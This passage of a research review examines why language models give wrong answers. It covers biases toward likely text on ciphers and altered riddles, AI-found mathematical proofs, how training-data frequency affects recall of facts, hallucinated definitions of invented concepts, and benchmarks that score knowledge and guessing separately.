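Accuracy can also fall when the rule stays the same and only the correct answer becomes less likely as a piece of text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted this from the fact that models learn by autoregression, which means predicting each word from the ones before it. The "embers" are traces of this training in tasks where the likelihood of a text should not matter.

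One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Decoding is mechanical, so an ordinary sentence should be no easier to recover than a jumble of words. But GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. When reversing a list of words, it was correct 97% of the time if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was not.

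Bayes' rule shows how the likelihood of an answer can interfere with a mechanical task:

P(answer | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | answer) × P(answer)

P(cipher text | answer) measures how well the answer fits the letters, and P(answer) measures how common such a text is in general. P(answer) makes no difference for a perfect decoder, because only one answer fits the letters, but it can decide the outcome for an uncertain one. Suppose the true message fits the letters 50 times as well as some more ordinary sentence, but the ordinary sentence is 1,000 times as common. The decoder then rates the ordinary sentence 20 times as probable as the true message.

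The frequency of the rule mattered here too. A shift of 13 places is over 100 times as common in Internet text as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded one message with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The first four words have the right lengths, and the fourth is correct, but the rest is unrelated to the message, much like the neural translations that drifted away from their German originals.

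Models sometimes get a rare version of a task wrong without giving the answer to the common version. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When McCoy and colleagues changed the numbers in the formula to 7/5 and 31, it answered 457.6. The correct answer is 490.2, and the Fahrenheit formula gives 622.4, so GPT-4 had not simply used the familiar formula. It seems to have been less accurate at a calculation that rarely appears in the training text.

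A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran some of these tests on a preview of o1, a model that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* reports that the penalty for rare rules almost disappeared on the original tasks. For example, o1 correctly formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% from the first letters. The gap returned on harder tasks. When sorting words that all began with the same letter, o1 did better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also decoded messages better when the letters were shifted by 13 than by 12, unless the message was a very likely one.

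The effect of likely answers was more persistent. On ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely hidden messages to 92% for the most likely. It also used more hidden reasoning tokens on the unlikely ones. McCoy and colleagues suggest that likely text could have an advantage both when a model writes each step of its reasoning and when it chooses between lines of reasoning. They propose running code for such tasks, since code decodes jumbled text as easily as a sentence.

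### Reasoning steps as a learned pattern

Even if writing out steps helps models with rare rules, the steps may themselves be a familiar pattern rather than follow from the problem. This is hard to check in a commercial model because outsiders don't know what was in its training data. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training small models from scratch on data they made themselves.

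The models worked with short strings of letters and two operations. "Rotate" moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem combined two operations, and the models learned to write the intermediate string before the final answer. They got everything right on combinations from the training data. The table shows their results on combinations missing from the training data.

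| Combinations in training | Combination tested | Correct steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except shift twice | Shift twice | 100% | 0.01% |
| All except rotate twice | Rotate twice | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate, then shift | Shift, then rotate | 0% | 100% |
| Shift, then rotate | Rotate, then shift | 0% | 100% |

Zhao and colleagues explain these results by saying that the models continue with the most similar combination they have seen. Asked to shift APPLE twice, such a model would correctly write PPLEA but then rotate its letters by 13, which gives CCYRN instead of PLEAP. The failure on "rotate twice" is especially revealing because two rotations by 13 restore the original string, so the models only had to copy the string they were given.

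The same cause also produces the opposite result, in which the steps are wrong but the answer is right. Rotating APPLE and then shifting it gives CCYRN, and so does shifting it first. A model that has learned only one order can therefore write the wrong intermediate string and still reach the correct answer, so the answer doesn't show whether the model followed the instructions.

Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three and five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to make their reasoning the length they had learned. Small changes to the question's format, such as a stray token, lowered accuracy too.

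Zhao and colleagues support their account with a theorem, which in simplified form is:

expected error in use ≤ average error in training + 2B × Δ + a term that shrinks with more data

B is the largest possible error on one example, and Δ measures how much the two distributions differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The theorem only sets an upper limit on the error. For a combination that never occurs in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, twice the largest possible error. A model that had learned both operations properly would make no errors at the same Δ. In the experiments, these models failed to learn them, but the theorem doesn't imply that they had to fail.

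Small models trained on letter puzzles may not represent large ones trained on a large part of the Internet. A model trained on only two operations, in three combinations, has little chance to learn that operations combine freely, while ordinary text contains a vast number of procedures in many combinations. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their data may not capture the richness of natural language. They found similar results in models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B after fine-tuning on the letter puzzles. But fine-tuning on a narrow task can itself make a model's behavior narrower, so these results only partly address the concern.

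The models quickly learned to handle the missing combination when it made up just 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. The researchers take this as a sign that success depends on having seen similar patterns. The result also suggests that the failure is less deep than it looked, because the models already had nearly everything they needed, much as GPT-4 did when one worked example was enough for base 8.

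### Altered problems in 2026

The base-nine results from 2023 don't indicate how current models perform, since o1 had already handled most simple rule changes well. More recent tests have found subtler errors on questions that closely resemble a famous problem but have a different answer.

In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that his horse is named Friday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second Friday to Monday, which removes the puzzle because three days after Friday is Monday. They altered 30 riddles this way and gave both versions to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. In 90.8% of the errors on altered riddles, the model had looked for a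 trick.

The researchers also tested whether the models had memorized the riddles by supplying the first 40% of each one and asking for the rest. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. One would expect this pattern if the memorized solution gets in the way, whereas a general weakness in reasoning would lower both scores.

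Fascendini and colleagues argue that the models did not check whether a question needed a trick, though they grant that assuming one could be statistically rational. A question in the form of a riddle is arguably nearly always a riddle, and someone who describes losing three of ten peaches and having seven left, then asks how that is possible, seems to expect a joke. The scoring also accepted unintended answers if they were logically valid, so models did not lose marks just for overly clever answers.

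None of the nine models used its extended reasoning mode, and the prompt asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. These conditions are probably an important limitation. The size of the drop still varied greatly between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually answered altered riddles as if they had no trick, while each of the other eight answered as if there were one in more than a third of cases.

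*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), a study of probability puzzles, suggests that reasoning at length helps. In the Monty Hall problem, a player picks one of three doors, and a host who knows where the prize is opens another door with no prize behind it. The player then wins two times in three by switching to the remaining door. The study includes an altered version in which the player should not switch, but several models still recommended switching. When the researchers compared classic puzzles with disguised versions, the models without active step-by-step reasoning, such as GLM 5 and Grok 4, did worst.

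More capable models don't reliably avoid this problem. *MedEinst* (2026) tested models on medical cases that looked typical of one disease but contained details pointing to another. It found no meaningful correlation between a model's size and how well it resisted the familiar diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the best at ordinary cases, yet it wrongly gave the familiar diagnosis 60.9% of the time, more often than some less capable models. GPT-5 also combined high accuracy on ordinary cases with a strong bias toward the familiar diagnosis. The researchers suggest that models with a better grasp of what is typical have more trouble overriding a typical answer. This would match the riddles, where memorizing the original made the altered version harder.

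Ciphers still caused errors in at least some circumstances. In *Rashid* (2026), researchers enciphered texts in Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French and asked GPT-5.1 to decipher them and translate them into English. GPT-5.1 consistently identified the hidden language as English for all four. When the script was not Latin, it described the text as English words or letters that someone had mapped onto the foreign characters. Its translations averaged 36 on a measure of character overlap with the correct translation, while successful deciphering should have reached 61. This task is much harder than undoing a known shift, and many people would also fail at it. The choice of English is notable because it is the language one would guess from the training data without looking at the text.

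The changes in these newer tests are ones that the question does not announce. The base-nine prompt stated that all numbers were in base nine, and o1's prompts likewise spelled out the rare rule. Nobody tells a model that the riddle has lost its trick or that one symptom rules out the obvious disease. The model has to notice this for itself, and the resemblance to a familiar problem makes it less likely to. (Letter-string analogies and the grid puzzles known as ARC also test whether a solver can find an unstated rule.)

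### New proofs of old conjectures

In 2026, language models turned out to be very good at mathematical research, where the solution to an open problem is not in the training text. We would expect them to be poor at it if they could only replay familiar procedures.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about the unit distance problem. The problem is to find the largest possible number of pairs among n points in a plane that are exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the work was innovative because it used ideas from a distant area of mathematics, and human mathematicians improved on the result within weeks. In August, OpenAI followed with ten more results, including the first proof that non-sofic groups exist, which settled a central open question in group theory. *Ten advances in mathematics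 and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI's paper, came with certificates in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

In another 2026 result, AI found a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had said could not exist. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians now think the paper is wrong, and that it may be one reason they had struggled to find the object. An AI that only repeated the literature would have concluded that the object did not exist.

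On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results from one internal model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns lists of equations of the form xᵢ − xⱼ = b, in arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. The conjecture is that even when some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding values that satisfy just 1% of them is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast method.

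The proof depends on a code, here a way of writing information so that a few spot checks can reveal errors. Earlier attempts used two standard codes, the Long Code and the Hadamard Code, and got stuck. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, wrote that the new proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quotes her in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

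A month later, the company Physical Superintelligence used an internal Claude model to find a proof of a conjecture that Aaronson had made with Andris Ambainis in 2009. The proof rules out a large quantum speedup for a broad class of yes-or-no questions about random data. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, Aaronson (2026) notes that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have also gone through and understood it.

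The new code can be described as a recombination of known parts. After studying the proof for several weeks, Moshkovitz described its main innovation as "Hadamard with a noise test", and the Hadamard Code is decades old. Human mathematicians also build on known parts, but they had failed to find this combination. Base-nine addition is another new combination of known parts, on a far smaller scale. If a model can combine such parts in the way a problem requires, the strongest form of the pattern view is wrong, because it rules this out.

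### What a machine check changes

These successes came in a field where one can find out whether an answer is right and throw away the wrong ones. Suppose each attempt at a proof succeeds with probability p. The chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of producing a correct proof on each independent attempt, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of 300 attempts is correct. A mathematician with a proof checker could then identify a correct proof, while a user of the same model who trusted a single answer would be wrong 99 times in 100.

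The published successes therefore overstate how often a model is right when it attempts something new. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that OpenAI announced its ten results in August without revealing how many other problems it had tried. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI confirmed the company had tried other major problems without success. For the October release, Aaronson reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems and solved around a tenth of them, using roughly three hours of heavy computation for each problem it solved.

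One in ten is a very high success rate for problems on which whole research communities had spent years. It also means that discarding failures can't explain the successes. A checker can reject bad proofs but can't produce new ones, and no plausible number of random recombinations would produce a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, so the new code had to come from the model.

On the other nine-tenths of the problems, the model could have reported that it was stuck or written a convincing proof with a mistake in it. The success rate doesn't distinguish between these outcomes, yet the difference matters more than the rate for understanding fluent errors. The October release contained at least one mistake, a claim of partial progress on the Hodge conjecture that OpenAI retracted because of a sign error. Only some of the 372 results had Lean certificates.

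The Unique Games proof also shows that badly written work can be correct. Moshkovitz found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without help from AI, and complained that its citations were often irrelevant and confusing. A reader who judged the proof by its prose would have rejected it, just as readers accept hallucinations because they are well written. Writing quality is therefore poor evidence of accuracy, and the Lean certificate is valuable because it doesn't depend on the writing.

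The mathematical model had hours to work on its proofs and a way to check the results, whereas the models in the study of altered riddles had extended reasoning turned off and had to answer immediately. To learn which difference matters more, researchers could give the mathematical model altered riddles under both conditions. The o1 results suggest that time to reason alone removes many of the errors, though it left a large gap between likely and unlikely messages. A proof checker could not close that gap for a medical diagnosis, because a diagnosis has no formal statement to check. The pattern view is therefore most convincing for quick, unchecked answers to questions that look more familiar than they are.

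## Do errors grow with distance from the training data?

The four explanations lead to two main predictions about where errors occur. If missing facts are the cause, models should make more errors on facts that are rarer in the training data. The default-answer view predicts much the same, because a less familiar question has less influence on the answer. The pattern view instead predicts many errors on things the model knows. So does the view that internal signals fail to control the output, if a correct answer inside the model can fail to affect the output just as a sign of ignorance can. Experiments support both predictions, but how much they support each depends heavily on what counts as knowing a fact.

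### Counting the documents behind a fact

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents relevant to individual trivia questions. A document counted as relevant to "In what city was the poet Dante born?" if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, rose from 25% on questions with about 10 relevant documents to over 55% on those with about 10,000.

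A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. When the researchers read a sample of 300 relevant documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question. Simpler counts were still worse predictors of accuracy. Among questions whose two names rarely appeared together, the number of documents mentioning just one of them did not predict accuracy. So a model needs to have seen the link between Dante and Florence, not just a lot about Dante. This fits the Karpathy example, in which Claude recognized a name but lacked the fact.

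Questions about rare facts might also just be harder. To test this, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model, deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions from the training data, and retrained it from scratch. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but barely changed on those with few, which the model had mostly got wrong anyway. The number of relevant documents therefore affects accuracy directly.

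Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) repeated the comparison in *NanoKnow* with nanochat, a family of small models whose entire training collection of 97 million documents is public. They used another language model to check that each document answered the question. Accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with more than 50 such documents as on those with 1 to 5. When they found at least one such document, a model with 1.9 billion parameters was right on about 20% of questions in one set and 11% in another, but when they found none, it was right on only 0.8% and 1.5%. The smallest nanochat models got almost everything wrong however often the answer had appeared, so repetition helps only if a model is large enough to store the fact.

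These studies measured accuracy, so they show when a model lacks the right answer but not whether it then invents one or abstains.

Studies can also miss the effect of frequency by counting the wrong thing. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested how well leading models assign codes from SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of medical concepts. How common a concept was barely correlated with how often models hallucinated its code (−0.04, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation and 0 none). But the researchers estimated frequency from 100,000 hospital discharge summaries, not from the models' training data. A disease can also be common in medical writing while its code almost never appears beside its name. As with Dante and Florence, it would be more useful to count how often the name and the code appear together.

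Even a good count leaves much unexplained, because a model may get a fact right under one name and wrong under another. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when asked about Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms. It gave the wrong sport for José García Castro but the right one for Pepillo II, who is the same person. In a preliminary test of this model, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the name switched the answer between right and wrong in 23.7% of pairs (*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*).

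Nishida and colleagues then tested 13 models on a larger set of questions. In the models with public training data, accuracy rose with how often the person or thing appeared under any name and with how often the particular name appeared. But when either frequency was held constant, the other's correlation with accuracy was never above 0.2.

### Questions about things that don't exist

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested the extreme case, in which the training data contains nothing about the subject. They built more than 60,000 non-existent concepts by recombining parts of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Another language model judged whether each answer abstained, and all those that did not counted as hallucinations.

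They tested six open models on the full set: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Mistral 7B. On average, the models invented a meaning in 33.4% of cases but wrongly affirmed that the concept existed in only 16.2%. Overall hallucination rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama to 73.3% for Gemma 3. When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" took place, Gemma 3 replied that it happened in North Tarrytown, New York, and was also known as the "North Tarrytown train disaster".

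The table shows hallucination rates on a smaller set of invented terms, which Jung and Gonen also gave to some of Google's commercial models.

| Model | Asked if it exists | Asked its meaning | Asked its date | Asked its place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 40.5% | 22.3% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |
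| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |

Jung and Gonen explain the gap by presupposition. Asking what a term means presupposes that it exists, whereas asking whether it exists does not, and models tend to go along with the presupposition. This can only be part of the explanation, because questions about dates and places also presuppose that the term exists, yet Llama and Qwen rarely invented answers to those. Jung and Gonen suggest that a question about meaning also allows a wider range of plausible answers. The way they built the terms probably contributes too. For example, a model whose training data included both words in "levamisole dermatitis" can easily combine them into a meaning, but neither word suggests a date.

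Distance from the training data can't explain the gap either, because the terms are absent from the data whichever question the user asks. Gemini 3.6 Flash wrongly affirmed only 6% of the terms but supplied a meaning for 42%, so it must have defined many terms that it would not have called real if asked directly. This supports the view that models often have some sign that a name is unfamiliar but do not use it when the question steers them towards an answer.

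Jung and Gonen also compared invented concepts with real ones that were rare (at most 15 occurrences in the collection) or common (at least 500). Across 64 combinations of model, question type and concept type, how often models abstained on invented concepts correlated strongly with how often they abstained on rare ones (0.78) but only weakly for common ones (0.31). Models therefore respond to rare concepts much as they do to invented ones, as expected if familiarity drives abstention. However, some models abstain more in general. The three that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on common ones.

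### Right answers that lose out inside the model

A wrong answer doesn't prove that the right one was missing. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, looked at the probabilities a model assigns just before it writes the first token of a short answer. They added up the probability of every token that could begin the correct answer:

P_mass = p(v₁ | question) + … + p(vₙ | question)

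Here v₁ to vₙ are the first tokens of the accepted names for the answer. In one example, the answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave "Saint" a probability of 0.24, "St" 0.12 and "C" 0.13, and the total for all accepted first tokens was about 0.50. But the program picked the most probable single token, which was "Mos" at 0.31, so the model answered wrongly even though the correct answer had a higher total probability.

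Yeom and colleagues counted an error as a "commitment failure" if P_mass was at least 0.2. In nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, 16% to 47% of wrong answers were commitment failures, and the share rose with model size. The table gives the results for Llama on 3,000 questions. The last column counts only commitment failures in which the model's first token could not begin the correct answer.

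| Llama model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | Wrong from the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2,559 | 401 (16%) | 84 (3%) |
| 3B | 2,054 | 577 (28%) | 157 (8%) |
| 8B | 2,018 | 657 (33%) | 178 (9%) |
| 70B | 1,659 | 780 (47%) | 170 (10%) |

In about 80% of the commitment failures, the model's answer started with a correct token and then went wrong. When the answer was Adam Smith, one model wrote "Adam Levine". Such cases are poor evidence that the model had the right answer, because the probability of "Adam" may have come entirely from "Adam Levine". Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that P_mass can't distinguish probability meant for one name from probability meant for the other. The stricter cases in the last column make up between 2.9% and 10.2% of all errors across the nine models, so the headline range of 16 to 47% overstates how often a model clearly favored the right answer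 and still missed it.

Even the number of strict cases roughly doubled with size in the Llama models, while total errors fell by a third. In these cases, the probability of the wrong first token rose from 0.33 in the smallest Llama model to 0.49 in the largest. It stayed near 0.3 in versions without instruction tuning, so instruction tuning seems to make large models put more probability on one answer, whether it is right or wrong.

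In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) looked for the right answer earlier in the computation, in the middle layers of eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They decoded each layer's internal state into scores for possible next tokens. They called a failure "readable" if the first token of the right answer scored higher than the first tokens of up to eight wrong answers of the same kind, such as other cities for a question about a birthplace.

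Depending on the model, one decoding method recovered the correct answer in 23 to 42% of failures, another in 33 to 43%, and a third in 27 to 31%. A version of the third method trained on random labels did so in 10 to 15%, close to the 11% expected from a random choice among nine candidates. The middle layers therefore carry some information about answers that the model fails to give. But all three methods agreed on only 10 to 16% of failures, and Ruscio and Thompson claim only that an answer can be decoded, not that the model knows it.

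They then increased the right token's support in the final layer to the level typical of successful answers. The token then ranked first in 83 to 92% of failures. Readable answers were no easier to recover than the others, which suggests they had not been close to coming out. After the correct first token, the model completed the full answer correctly in only 31 to 38% of cases. The edit can't serve as a remedy because applying it requires knowing the answer.

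Another of their experiments gives clearer evidence of stored facts. For each model, they found between 18 and 45 questions that it answered correctly in one prompt format and wrongly in another. Copying the internal state from the successful version into the failing one, about three-quarters of the way through the network, made the correct token the model's top prediction in 56 to 89% of cases, compared with at most 12% when the state came from a different question. In these cases the model had evidently stored the fact, but whether it gave the right answer depended on the prompt format.

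Ruscio and Thompson also tested whether models default to common words when they fail. In 67 to 82% of failures, the average final state already favored the wrong token over the right one, and this preference correlated with how common a token is in ordinary text. But removing the part of the state associated with word frequency corrected only 2 to 5% of failures, so a bias toward common words is at most a small part of the cause.

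### Facts known separately but not used together

Another way to find out whether a model knows a fact is to ask for it separately. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that broadly fits both, adds one fact that rules out one of them, and asks which scientist it describes. Their illustrative example describes a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" and gives Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as the options. A model that misses the "not" and follows the usual association between relativity and Einstein will choose Einstein.

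For each question, the researchers also asked the model separately about the decisive fact, once for each scientist. They counted the facts as known if the model answered correctly both times. The table shows the results for the settings with less reasoning or none.

| Model | Errors overall | Errors when both facts known | Errors otherwise | Share of errors with both facts known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
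| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 2.0% | 19.0% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 7.9% | 34.5% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 19.0% | 39.7% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 34.5% | 41.3% | 55% |

All four models made most of their errors on questions for which they had correctly given both facts when asked separately. This is partly because they got both facts right for most questions, so the share of errors can't by itself show how much missing knowledge matters. Gemini got both right for 97% of questions, and its error rate was more than nine times as high on the remaining 3%. For DeepSeek, getting both facts right made little difference to the error rate. A model may also have answered some of the separate questions correctly by luck.

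When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, the error rates of Gemini, GPT-5.2 and Claude fell to nearly zero and DeepSeek's to 3.4%. The models can therefore compare two sets of facts when the prompt supplies them, but they often fail to recall the relevant fact when they need it.

Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to associations that are more frequent in the training data. They support this with a theorem, which in simplified form is:

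P(shortcut answer) / P(right answer) ≳ π(shortcut) / π(right path)

Here π is how often each association occurs in training. The theorem assumes that the rest of the question does not change the balance between the two associations, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The researchers also could not measure these frequencies, because the commercial models' training data is secret.

Hu and colleagues did test a simpler version of the idea, that models just pick the more famous scientist, using Wikipedia page views, article length and links to measure fame. Error rates were lower, not higher, when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, and also lower when either scientist was in the top 1% for fame. They conclude that any shortcut must involve specific associations, such as a person's awards or institution. Even in a test designed around known facts, models did better on people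 who probably appeared more often in their training data.

Another test used questions that required no recall. One example asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models advise walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to be at the car wash. On 500 everyday questions of this kind, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. These errors fit the pattern view well, and missing facts can't explain them.

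### Rare facts that are stored but hard to recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that rarity contributes to failure to use knowledge, so the two are not simply rival causes. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the passage that leads up to it, either by continuing the text or by answering a question at the end. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer all four questions about it without the passage. Two of these questions reversed the fact, for example by asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis played its first gig.

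GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33% without step-by-step reasoning. The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results for facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages.

| | Least-viewed pages | Most-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled directly | 63.3% | 84.6% |

Rarity had little effect on whether the model had stored a fact, but it strongly affected whether the model could recall it. Kandpal and colleagues' finding that accuracy rises with the number of documents therefore doesn't show that the rarer facts are missing. Accuracy would rise in the same way if the model had stored nearly all the facts but had more trouble recalling the rare ones.

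Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests but counts as recalled only if it passes all four of another set. The definitions don't explain why the gap is wider for rare facts. The tested facts come from Wikipedia and are fairly prominent, so the results don't apply to a birthday printed in a single obituary, which a model may well not have stored at all.

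### What would settle the point

These studies use very different standards for deciding that a model knows a fact. Yeom and colleagues require the model to give the right first token some probability, while Ruscio and Thompson require a readable trace of the fact in the middle layers. Hu and colleagues require correct answers to two separate questions, and Calderon and colleagues require a correct answer with the original passage as a cue. None of them checked whether the fact was in the training data, so they could not tell a recalled fact from a good guess.

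*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) made this check for OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data anyone can search. On four-option questions, the largest model was right 92% of the time about frequently mentioned subjects, 68% about subjects that appeared exactly once, and 44% about news events later than its training data. The 44% figure is somewhat too low because the researchers had removed every question that any of their models could answer without the options, but some gap remained when they kept those questions in.

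Ye and colleagues also asked the largest model to judge its own answers. It judged about 80 to 84% of them correctly on material from its training data, but only 53 to 55% on later events, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. They also argue that the smallest model had encoded many of the facts about subjects mentioned only once, because a classifier reading its internal states scored 84% while the model answered only 54% correctly. These two percentages are not comparable, because the classifier's score measures how well right and wrong answers can be told apart, not what share of the facts the model has stored.

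A more decisive test would combine these methods on a single open model. Researchers would count the training documents that state each fact, ask the model for the fact with and without its original passage, and then use the fact in a question with a tempting wrong answer. They would need to group mentions of the same person under different names. *LMEnt* (2025) provides a suitable collection, with 400 million marked mentions of 7.3 million people, places and other things.

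Researchers could then retrain the model with some of the documents added or removed, as Kandpal and colleagues did. If missing facts are the main cause, most errors should involve facts that the training data never states, and adding documents that state those facts should remove the errors. If competing associations are the main cause, many errors should remain even when the model can recall the fact on its own, and removing documents that support the tempting wrong answer should reduce those errors.

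## Do larger models, longer reasoning and search remove the errors?

If a model errs because it lacks facts, it should improve when developers let it search the web or make it larger, since a larger model can store more. Neither change should help much if the model applies a familiar procedure in the wrong place. Time to check its steps should help more. The remedies developers have tried are therefore rough tests of the four explanations, and the table lists the results one would expect under each explanation.

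| Explanation | Larger model | Longer reasoning | Web search | Training to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing facts and rewarded guessing | Fewer errors, except on the rarest facts | Little change | Far fewer errors on published facts | Far fewer errors |
| Default answer | Fewer questions count as unfamiliar | Little change | Fewer errors, as the prompt now holds usable information | Fewer errors, if the examples match the model's gaps |
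| Signal that fails to control the output | Unclear | Some help, if the signal has more chances to act | Fewer errors, if the signal triggers a search | Fewer errors, with few right answers lost |
| Familiar patterns | Little change, or more errors on altered problems | Fewer errors | Little change | Little change |

Developers usually change several of these things at once, so the most useful comparisons are between models that differ a lot in one respect and little in the others.

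### Measuring knowledge and guessing separately

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model guesses or abstains. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) therefore scored knowledge and guessing separately in *AA-Omniscience*. They work at Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and has run this test on new ones since November 2025.

The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. One asks for the heating value of coal coke made from bituminous coal, in million Btu per short ton (24.8). The models have no search engine or other tools, and the prompt tells them that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model marks each reply as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a), which gives three scores:

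accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. The rest are questions it answered partially or not at all. When Gemini 3 Flash scored 91%, TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* explained that this did not mean 91% of its answers were false.

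GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right. Its hallucination rate on the other 61% was 81%, so it answered about half of all questions wrongly (0.81 × 61% ≈ 49%). Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, got only 16% right, but its hallucination rate on the rest was 26%, so it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly (0.26 × 84%). The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published scores and leave out partially correct answers.

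| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Chance that a definite answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | 49% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 42% |

Haiku made fewer than half as many errors as GPT-5, but the answers it did give were no more likely to be correct. Its hallucination rate was low because it often declined to answer.

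### Scores in December 2026

The highest accuracy has since doubled. On the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right and has an index of 67, so it gets about 12% wrong. The questions did not get easier, since models scored 2 points lower on average after Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that models had largely mastered and corrected ambiguous ones in October 2026.

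Fable 5.2 answered 12% of the questions wrongly, which is about 57% of the 21% it didn't answer correctly, so it still guesses more often than not when it can't give the right answer. With GPT-5's hallucination rate of 81%, it would have answered 17% wrongly. Most of the improvement from GPT-5's 49% therefore comes from answering more questions correctly, and a smaller part from guessing less often when it can't.

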